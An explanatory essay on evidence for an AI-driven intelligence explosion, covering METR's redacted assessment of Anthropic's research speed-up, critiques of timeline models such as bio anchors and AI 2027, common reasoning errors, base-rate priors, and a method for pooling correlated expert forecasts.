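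- Software progress in turn needs both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips don't increase, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, which is four to nine times.
- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, researchers need a larger boost to keep it up, maybe about ten times.

The figures of ten and twelve are close, but one comes from a rough calculation and the other from an emoji poll. The same kind of reasoning had led to a different conclusion in the spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that making labour four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, and took that as a reason to doubt the fourfold figure. Its best guess was that labour had become about 1.55 times as fast.

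Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR's 80 per cent is too high. If AI helps researchers come up with more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Tripling both inputs would triple the pace of progress, but tripling labour alone would make it only about 1.8 times as fast. Once he allows for this growth in experiment compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He says this result doesn't depend on the exact formula.

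If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the change in proportional terms, AI alone has made progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. At 50 per cent, it has made progress 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as fast. These figures exclude the contribution of extra chips, which makes them more relevant for predicting a software-driven explosion, since AI can write better code overnight but can't build a chip factory that quickly. When describing the past, it is fair to credit AI with the chips' contribution too, on the grounds that Anthropic only needed them because AI was producing so many ideas.

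### Other signs that AI is taking over the work

Anthropic has also reported that the share of its research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

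The rise is large, but the total number of tasks may have grown too. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month and AI handles one of them. AI then becomes good enough to run 34 small experiments a month that nobody would have bothered with before, while people keep doing the same 99 tasks. AI's share rises from 1 per cent to 26 per cent (35 of 134 tasks), even though it hasn't taken over any work that people used to do. There is no sign that this explains the whole rise, but the researcher who mentioned skipped experiments was describing something like it.

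The extrapolation also depends heavily on the assumed pattern of growth. If the share keeps rising in a straight line, having gone from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, it reaches 100 per cent around November 2027. If the odds (the share divided by the remainder) keep multiplying at the same rate instead, the share passes 90 per cent in January 2027. It could also stall at 60 per cent if the remaining work is of a different kind.

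METR's time horizons give a longer series. The length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every 131 days, or grows about sevenfold each year. Progress is rapid, but the steady doubling time means it isn't accelerating. Measuring it is also getting harder. If AI can do eight-hour tasks this year and the trend holds, testing it next year will require tasks of about 55 hours, and someone has to find out how long they take a person. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, goes on to describe those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

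Perhaps the most interesting indicator is a measure of research judgement, which many of the researchers interviewed in 2025 expected to be the hard part. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill made no difference. The model used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

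This matters for the objection that AI researchers would run out of chips, because a shortage limits them less if they need fewer than half as many chips to learn the same thing. But there were only eight tasks, and in each one somebody had already chosen the question. Choosing a good experiment within a project is easier to test than choosing a good project, and may also be easier to do.

### More code doesn't always mean more software

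In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam published an article called *Where's the intelligence explosion?* The question is reasonable, because if AI has made programmers several times as productive, the world should by now have a lot more good software.

The evidence from ordinary companies is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share later reversed didn't rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't increase to match. The missing gains were presumably lost to reviewing, testing, deciding what to build, and writing code that nobody needed.

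A count of lines of code can greatly overstate how much AI increases research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI now lets them produce eight times as much code of the same quality. If every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, output can at most double, because the other work takes as long as before. If extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, and the two count equally, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

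That is a good reason to ignore boasts about how much code AI writes. It is a weaker objection to METR's estimate, which is based on how good the finished models are, because better models are the output of AI research, just as releases are the output of a software firm. AI companies may also benefit more from extra code than other firms do, since a quick experiment is useful to them even if they throw the program away afterwards.

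### Is this an explosion yet?

At twice its old pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in two. That is a big change but well short of an intelligence explosion, and the speed-up could stay at its present size instead of leading to further speed-ups.

METR's data cover about a year at the new pace, which is enough to detect a steeper line but hardly enough to tell whether it is also bending upwards. The AI Futures Project compares an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 with one of 1.7 in November. If both figures were right, AI's contribution would be growing quickly, but both are rough estimates, so the trend is very uncertain.

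Even a real rise in the growth rate needn't come from a feedback loop. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 that triples every year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold. Their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270, growing 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold, although each company's growth rate stays constant.

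Cotra argues that even a constant pace is a sign of the loop at work. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, while faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. Without extra growth in chips, the help from AI therefore has to keep increasing just to hold progress at twice its former speed. If the gains compound instead, she calculates that progress would lead to superintelligence within a year, in what she calls a naive extrapolation. It assumes that nothing gets in the way, which is the main thing people disagree about.

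Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding most relevant to an intelligence explosion, but outsiders can do little to check it because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. So the public evidence is fairly good that progress has sped up at one company, weaker that AI is the main cause, and weaker still that the speed-up will be self-reinforcing.

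### How forecasters responded

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project takes METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's model, the project's most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4 per cent. The project estimated that the speed-up was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although events had lagged behind the scenario on most other measures.

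They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 per cent.

Lifland and colleagues forecast the date in several ways. Extrapolating the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty. Extrapolating from what staff reported about their own productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their older model that matched a speed-up of 1.7, the median was February 2027. These methods share many inputs, above all METR's report, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

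When a model gives something a 4 per cent chance and it seems to happen, either the model or the measurement was probably wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly concluded that their model was wrong, and they discuss several possible reasons without settling on one. It is reasonable to give some weight to measurement error too. At the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the change, AI's contribution is a speed-up of only 1.3^0.8, or about 1.2. That would fit the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz.

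Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was puzzled that METR's report surprised people so much. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its document on Opus 5.5, and it had put the figure at about 1.7 in a later document on a Haiku model. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying openly that things were moving fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz tells readers they should have made many of these updates "months ago". He also thinks some people are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

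He has a point. It was sensible to discount the companies' claims until somebody else had checked them, but not to ignore them completely. A reader who had believed half of what Anthropic reported in September would have had less to revise in November than one who had believed none of it.

Patel's and Christiano's short forecasts, described earlier, came out in the same fortnight, but these forecasters aren't all drawing on independent evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single reason they changed their minds, and anyone else who changed their mind because of it is relying on the same evidence. Patel had other reasons too, so his change of mind adds a little more evidence.

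### Relying on evidence that nobody else can check

METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

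Hardwig's chain of people trusting one another therefore ends, for nearly everyone, with a handful of METR staff. Goldman advises noticing how well an expert answers objections, but that doesn't help much here because the critics haven't seen most of the evidence. Tadepalli can show that AI's share may be under half on a plausible model, but METR can't publish the data that might show whether he is right. An outsider can either accept METR's word, with whatever discount seems right, or form a view without it.

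There are good reasons to take METR seriously. Anthropic didn't pay for the assessment, although it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR had sole control over its methods and conclusions. It also had the right to reveal when Anthropic removed something and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where material is missing, though not what it is, which is much better than a report that conceals the gaps.

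METR has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

It did something similar with the August report, in which Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe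 but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for dramatically faster progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

METR's finding is also more convincing because, according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. But METR measures dangerous capabilities, and that work becomes more important if AI is moving fast, so METR isn't free of interests either.

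Even if everyone acted in good faith, METR's access was limited. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, so METR saw only what the company was willing to show. Its fifteen interviews covered a small share of a large staff. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another team might have reached a different number from the same files.

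The terms also vary from one METR document to the next. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Under this arrangement, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't block a report. Because the terms differ, it helps to read the note on independence before deciding how much weight to give a METR review.

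Outsiders can be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress on gradable tasks has sped up, because the public scores also suggest it. They have less reason to trust the 80 per cent figure or the absence of bottlenecks. Both are the best guesses of a small, well-informed team, and METR presents the 80 per cent figure as a guess.

A second group with access to the same files would help more than any number of outside commentators. On 27 November, Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

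## Where does reasoning from first principles go wrong?

Anyone who doesn't want to rely on METR's judgment can instead reason about how an intelligence explosion would work. Several able people have done this in public for years, and their disputes and corrections show a lot about how such reasoning fails.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everybody else behind. Hanson, an economist, started from history. Tools help people make better tools, and sometimes a group of tools help improve one another especially quickly, but these "storms" usually run out. He wrote that no more than three in human history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grows.

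Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that wants money to improve its own tools in secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools, and the team dispersed after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small team of AIs would be different.

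Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that farming and industry were the wrong comparison and that farming in particular "sets too low a standard". He thought the arrival of human brains was a closer comparison. To him, the important factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes something it can use to produce more. An AI that improves its own design also improves the designer, which Engelbart did not do by inventing the mouse.

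Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about method. Hanson thought it was far too easy to invent a concept like recursivity and fit it to a handful of cases, so he preferred concepts that had already worked where there was plenty of data. Yudkowsky thought past growth rates were a good guide only while the same causes were at work, and that human brains had stayed much the same through the rise of farming and industry.

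Both criticisms were fair. Yudkowsky had no measured rate for his mechanism, so he couldn't tell whether the feedback loop would lead to an explosion or die out. Hanson extrapolated from about three cases, too few to test a pattern, and his decision to count changes in economic growth itself depended on a theory about what matters.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer on the speed of growth than their argument suggests, since the economy of scanned brains in Hanson's model doubles within months. But Yudkowsky thought one project might pull far ahead, while Hanson expected many people to share in the gains, because information had leaked between competitors during the rise of farming and industry.

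So far, Hanson looks right about who builds AI. It has taken companies with thousands of staff and enormous data centres, and several of them are at a similar stage. He looks less right about how it is built, because he had praised Cyc, a project to write common sense into a computer by hand, and modern AI got most of its knowledge from data. Yudkowsky had scorned people who hoped to get intelligence out of neural networks they didn't understand, but that is more or less what happened. A doubled pace at Anthropic fits both men's views, and neither's main claim has been tested yet, because no company has handed over all its research to AI.

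### Dating AI from the brain

Ajeya Cotra's forecast from "biological anchors" had far more numbers in it. She wrote it in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, years before her work at METR, and it became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. It had three steps:

- Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Nobody knew, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses from biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and one counted the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution.
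- Estimate how fast the computation available for training grows, as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and better algorithms make each chip go further.
- Find the date when the available amount reaches the required amount.

Cotra estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

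Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. Most of the forecast had held up, but the 2050s no longer looked plausible to him as a central date. Cotra had been nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, when they improved by about 200 per cent.

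Small differences in a growth rate matter a great deal over such a distance. Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and the target as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. If effective computing power grows by a factor of g each year, closing the gap takes

12 / log₁₀(g) years

| Yearly growth | Years to close the gap | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times, roughly what Cotra expected | 22 | 2042 |
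| 8.3 times, with only the algorithms corrected | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7 times, the measured rate | 12 | 2032 |

This calculation is much cruder than Cotra's model, which is why the first date isn't 2052. But it shows how one wrong number could ruin a careful forecast. A fuller recalculation of a later model built on hers gives about 2030.

The number came mainly from one paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't work directly towards a goal that nobody has reached. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where most of the gains have already been made. Cotra had acknowledged that, of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on this one.

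Yudkowsky (2021) had attacked a different part of the forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which imagines a conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec predicted that strong AI would arrive around 2010. He estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and worked out when a supercomputer would match it. He was almost exactly right about the supercomputer, which arrived in 2008, but strong AI didn't come with it.

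Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing power there is, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Moravec could extrapolate only the first. He couldn't infer the third from the brain, because a designer who knew enough could build a mind with far less computation than evolution used, and one who knew too little would need far more. Yudkowsky compares this to a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the current minimum.

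Alexander thinks Cotra did rather well in this dispute. Yudkowsky expected a change of approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and none has come. But he also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either through deep learning or through a better method found in the meantime, and deep learning now looks likely to produce it before then.

That doesn't make the anchors reliable. Nobody will know how much computation transformative AI requires until somebody builds it, so Alexander can say only that the estimate matches how far AI seems to have come. But the faster computing power grows, the less the anchor matters. At 10.7-fold growth a year, an estimate that is a thousand times too high makes the predicted date only about three years too late. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore decisive only if the anchor is wrong by a much larger factor, which he would say it easily could be.

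### A curve that reaches infinity

The model behind *AI 2027* was based on METR's time horizons rather than the brain. Its forecasters extended those horizons until AI could handle tasks long enough to make it a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model.

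His main target was the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave about 45 per cent weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as in their central case, then all the doublings together take

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, even before the model adds any speed-up from AI doing research. The starting point doesn't affect the date, so an AI that could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite time horizon on the same day as one that could do tasks lasting 15 minutes.

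The result depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. At 5 per cent, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at zero it never does. The measurements available at the time were not enough to determine this figure. titotal drew several curves that fitted them about equally well and gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from within a year to never.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, but said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of the next doubling depends on what the AI can already do. That is a reasonable answer about the 15 nanoseconds, but the forecast date still depends on a percentage nobody has measured.

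They had two main arguments for a curve that bends upwards. The first was that an AI better than people at everything could do tasks of any length that people can do, so its time horizon would be infinite and the curve has to shoot up at some point. The second was that the skills needed for long projects, such as planning and noticing mistakes, carry over from one project to another better than specialised knowledge does. But even if the first argument is right, the horizon could keep doubling at a steady pace for years before the bend begins. Eli Lifland's own intuition was that the bend would become substantial once AI could do tasks lasting weeks or months, and that the chosen curve was too steep for shorter tasks.

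titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it gave absurd values for how much AI had sped up research in the past. This was a bug, and fixing it moved the central date by about nine months. With other corrections, one of the model's median dates for a superhuman coder went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to 30. The forecasters paid titotal $500.

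In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicted a superhuman coder three to five years later than the old one had. With typical settings and the bending curve, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Better modelling changed the forecast more than new data did. About two years of the shift came from expecting less help from AI before it fully automates coding, partly because the old model had ignored the fact that software improvements get harder to find. Another year came from counting the chips that experiments need. The rest came from slower growth in chips and staff and from new estimates of the other inputs.

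But the new model still uses a bending curve. When Daniel Kokotajlo tried a steady exponential instead, full automation of coding came five years later, in 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the number that controls the bend could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The new model has 33 adjustable numbers, and METR's alternative has eight. Having fewer makes it easier to see which assumption produced the answer, though it doesn't make a model right.

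By November 2026 the same group expected an even more capable AI, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. If they are right this time, the old model will have been more accurate than the corrected one. Errors can cancel out, so removing only some of them can make a forecast worse. This is a reason to distrust a precise date even after critics have checked the code. In December 2025 Lifland moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, largely to allow for flaws he hadn't found and possible shortages of data.

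### Errors anyone can make

Most readers will never build a model with 33 inputs, but they can make similar mistakes in their heads. A common one is to treat a chain of steps as about as likely as each step. Suppose someone thinks that an explosion requires five things to happen, and that each has an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The whole chain then has a chance of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

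or 33 per cent. The argument feels more convincing than that because the reader agrees with every step. Detailed stories have the same effect. Lifland said on AXRP that he and his co-authors tried to get the big events of *AI 2027* right, but had to fill in many details they considered unlikely, such as exactly which goals the AIs would have. A reader can reject those details and still expect the big events.

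It is easy to make anything look unlikely by inventing enough steps. In 2022, somebody could have argued that to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an AI would have to understand the problems, know the relevant mathematics, find the key ideas, write rigorous proofs, catch its own mistakes and finish on time. If each of the six steps has a 60 per cent chance, multiplying them gives about 5 per cent. But an AI able to find the key ideas would probably manage most of the rest. If the first step has a 60 per cent chance and each later one has a 95 per cent chance given the steps before it, the overall chance is about 46 per cent.

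A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same event. Yudkowsky's argument against a 2050s forecast included two routes. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of working by some date, the chance that at least one worked would be 51 per cent. Before multiplying probabilities, it therefore helps to check whether each one takes the earlier steps as given, and whether the event could happen without those steps.

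People who take an outside view can get almost any answer by choosing what to compare AI with. Someone who looks at old predictions of human-level AI will find a long list of failures, while Kokotajlo looks at what critics said deep learning would never do and finds that it has passed one supposed limit after another. Both comparisons are biased, since the early predictions were bound to fail and people remember the limits that deep learning has passed better than those it hasn't. It helps to choose the comparison before looking up how it turned out, or to try several and see how much the answers differ.

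The last mistake is to accept an argument because one can't find a flaw in it. A well-known trick "proves" that 1 equals 2 by hiding a division by zero. Students who can't spot the error are still right to disbelieve the conclusion, because they already know that 1 doesn't equal 2. Nobody can check a forecast about AI so simply, so how strongly a reader's failure to find a flaw supports the forecast depends on how good the reader is at finding flaws. Suppose a reader gives a conclusion a 10 per cent chance, then studies an argument that would prove it if the argument were sound. If the reader would miss the flaw in half of all bad arguments of this kind, finding none should raise that chance to about 18 per cent. If the reader would miss it nine times out of ten, the chance should rise only to about 11 per cent.

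Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk to web developers, is about how a series of modest premises can lead clever people to an alarming conclusion. It begins with a case where reasoning from first principles worked. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire and concluded that it wouldn't. They could trust the answer because they understood the laws governing nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody has equally reliable laws for the returns to AI research.

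Sceptical arguments need the same scrutiny. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi has argued that there is no basis for saying AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030 through self-improvement, because nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a smarter one. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that the same argument would rule out predicting any new technology, since anyone who could describe an invention in that much detail would already be well on the way to making it. A good test for people who can't judge an argument directly is to apply it to a case whose outcome is known. In 2022, for example, nobody could have listed the operations an AI would need to carry out to win an olympiad gold medal, but AI has since reached that standard.

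### How low should the starting point be?

The philosopher Dan Williams makes a more careful case for doubt in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), where he defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, and doesn't deny what it can plainly do or claim that deep learning is about to hit a wall. Williams doubts three claims about the near future: that AI will soon automate most AI research and greatly speed up progress, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards.

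One of his reasons is a low prior, meaning a low probability before looking at the specific evidence. Extraordinary things rarely happen, and if all three claims are true, the largest and fastest change in human history will come within a few years. But he says none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. At most they show that the believers are wrong about speed and scale but right about the direction. He thinks collective decisions should give heavy weight to the possibility that the believers are right about everything.

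A "low" probability could mean one in ten or one in a million. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to estimate what probability someone should give to AGI if almost all they knew was when research began, how much effort had gone into it, and that it hadn't succeeded yet. His central estimate was about 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100.

A simple version of his method treats every year since 1956, when AI became a field of research, as one attempt. Suppose that before the first attempt, the chance of succeeding in that year was 1 in f. After n failed years, the chance of success within the next m years is

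m / (n + m + f − 1)

By 2026, researchers had been trying and failing to build AGI for about 70 years. If f is 2, as in the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's classic rule, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12 per cent. But f = 2 means researchers had an even chance of building AGI in their first year, which is far too optimistic. If f is 300, close to what Davidson preferred, the chance is 10/379, or about 3 per cent. Davidson got higher figures when he counted research effort or computing power instead of years, because both have grown so much that recent years contain a large share of all the attempts.

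So even someone who ignored everything AI can do would have no good reason to start from a probability of one in a million. Raising the probability from 12 per cent to 50 takes evidence about seven times as likely to appear if AGI is less than ten years away as if it isn't, and raising it from 3 per cent to 50 takes evidence about 37 times as likely. AI that writes most of the leading companies' code and has proved the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence, and it seems reasonable to think that it justifies most of that increase, if not all of it.

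But Davidson's question was about AGI, and an intelligence explosion also depends on whether research gets harder faster than the AI workforce grows. A low prior should therefore count more against some of Williams's three claims than others. There is now direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research, so the prior should count for little there. There is much less evidence that the whole world will change within a few years of superintelligence, and AI has so far had little effect on total output or employment. Someone could reasonably expect an intelligence explosion and still share most of Williams's doubts about what would follow.

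## How can a non-specialist combine expert opinion with the arguments?

Experts disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming soon, and people who reason from first principles have moved their dates by years after correcting a single input. A non-specialist who distrusts both still has to make plans, and a rough probability with visible workings is better than nothing. One way to get it has six steps:

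1. Fix the definition and the deadline.
2. Write down an independent impression.
3. Choose whom to listen to, and write down why.
4. Estimate how far those people copy one another.
5. Pool the numbers.
6. Name an observation that would change the result, and by how much.

Take the question of whether there will be an intelligence explosion before 2029.

### Definition, impression and sources

"Years of advances in months" is a good description but a poor forecasting question, because people would argue about whether it had happened. Borrowing a question that forecasters have already answered is easier. Patel describes Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo as disagreeing about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. This is a strict test, since AI research could speed up twentyfold in late 2028 without producing such AI before 2029.

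Even so, the two forecasts don't fit the question exactly. Erdil's figure of 10 to 20 per cent was for the three years to November 2029. Patel and Erdil both give Kokotajlo's figure only as more than 50 per cent. The latest forecasts from Kokotajlo's group, by Lifland and colleagues, also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. A reader who sees a one in ten chance of a slowdown that prevents an explosion would lower 50 per cent to 45. The example uses 20 and 50 per cent to keep the arithmetic simple.

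The reader should write down the independent impression before looking at the experts' numbers again. Suppose the reader gives a 30 per cent chance that AI will do nearly all AI research by early 2028. If so, they give a 40 per cent chance that progress keeps accelerating, and if that is also true, a 40 per cent chance that it produces AI better than every expert in time. The overall chance is

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.048

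or about 5 per cent.

Even that figure contains some hidden deference. A commenter on Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) points out that people who hear technical reasons for a date often think they are weighing the reasons when they are really trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments. If someone learned everything from one podcast, their own impression partly reflects its guests' views.

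Erdil and Kokotajlo are reasonable people to listen to on this question. Both specialise in it, have published their reasoning, and gave their numbers after METR's report. They also take opposite sides, which guards against what another commenter calls "anti-deference", as when someone hears the critic Gary Marcus say that deep learning can't lead to human-level AI and becomes more confident that it will.

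Choosing only these two is a judgement call. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent AI progress the most, but that is a weaker reason to ignore them about an intelligence explosion than about the pace of AI progress. Paul Christiano is hard to include because the estimate Patel reported from him, a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, is for a different event and a much shorter period. The reader would have to guess what he thinks about 2029.

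### Twenty experts can carry the weight of two

Clarke suspected that few of the people who quoted AI timelines had worked them out themselves. If so, people were treating each other's numbers as independent evidence, when those numbers might all come from the same ten or so people. Hearing the same view repeated would then make people more confident than they should be.

A third commenter had seen this happen. In about 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon reach a certain ability. They believed it because smart people they trusted said so, and some of those people had heard it from others who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The commenter had therefore heard something much closer to one independent forecast than to twelve, although Hassabis was proved right about a year later.

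Clarke then surveyed 91 forum users in October 2022. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that respondents most often deferred to Ajeya Cotra or relied on their own independent impression. They deferred next most often to Kokotajlo, Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano because the three relied on similar assumptions or arguments.

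The respondents were volunteers, and people like to say that they think for themselves, so they may have deferred more than they admitted. Anyone who deferred to Cotra by adopting her date also adopted her mistake about algorithms.

A simple formula shows how much to discount for shared errors. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and c is the average correlation between their errors. Averaging their forecasts is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

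n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

If c is 0, twenty experts count as twenty independent experts. If c is 0.1, they count as about seven, and if c is 0.5, about two. Unless c is close to 0, adding more experts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/c.

The formula comes from comparing variances. If each forecast's error has variance v, the error of the average of n forecasts has variance v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. With N independent forecasters, that variance would be v/N, and setting the two variances equal gives N. Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from each household. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same general conclusion, that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

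Nobody can measure c for an intelligence explosion, because nobody knows yet who is wrong. A reader has to guess it from what the forecasters have in common, which in November 2026 was a lot. METR's report was the biggest single influence on Lifland and colleagues. Patel cites the same report in the essay announcing his change of mind, and he thanks Thomas Larsen for helping to research and write the essay. Larsen and Lifland also wrote *AI 2027* together with three others (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

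Suppose a reader adds Lifland, Larsen and Patel to the list, and all three answer 50 per cent. Counting everyone equally gives four forecasts of 50 and one of 20, which average 44. But if the errors in the four forecasts of 50 have a correlation of 0.8, those four count as only 1.2 forecasters, and the average falls to 36, close to the 35 from Kokotajlo and Erdil alone.

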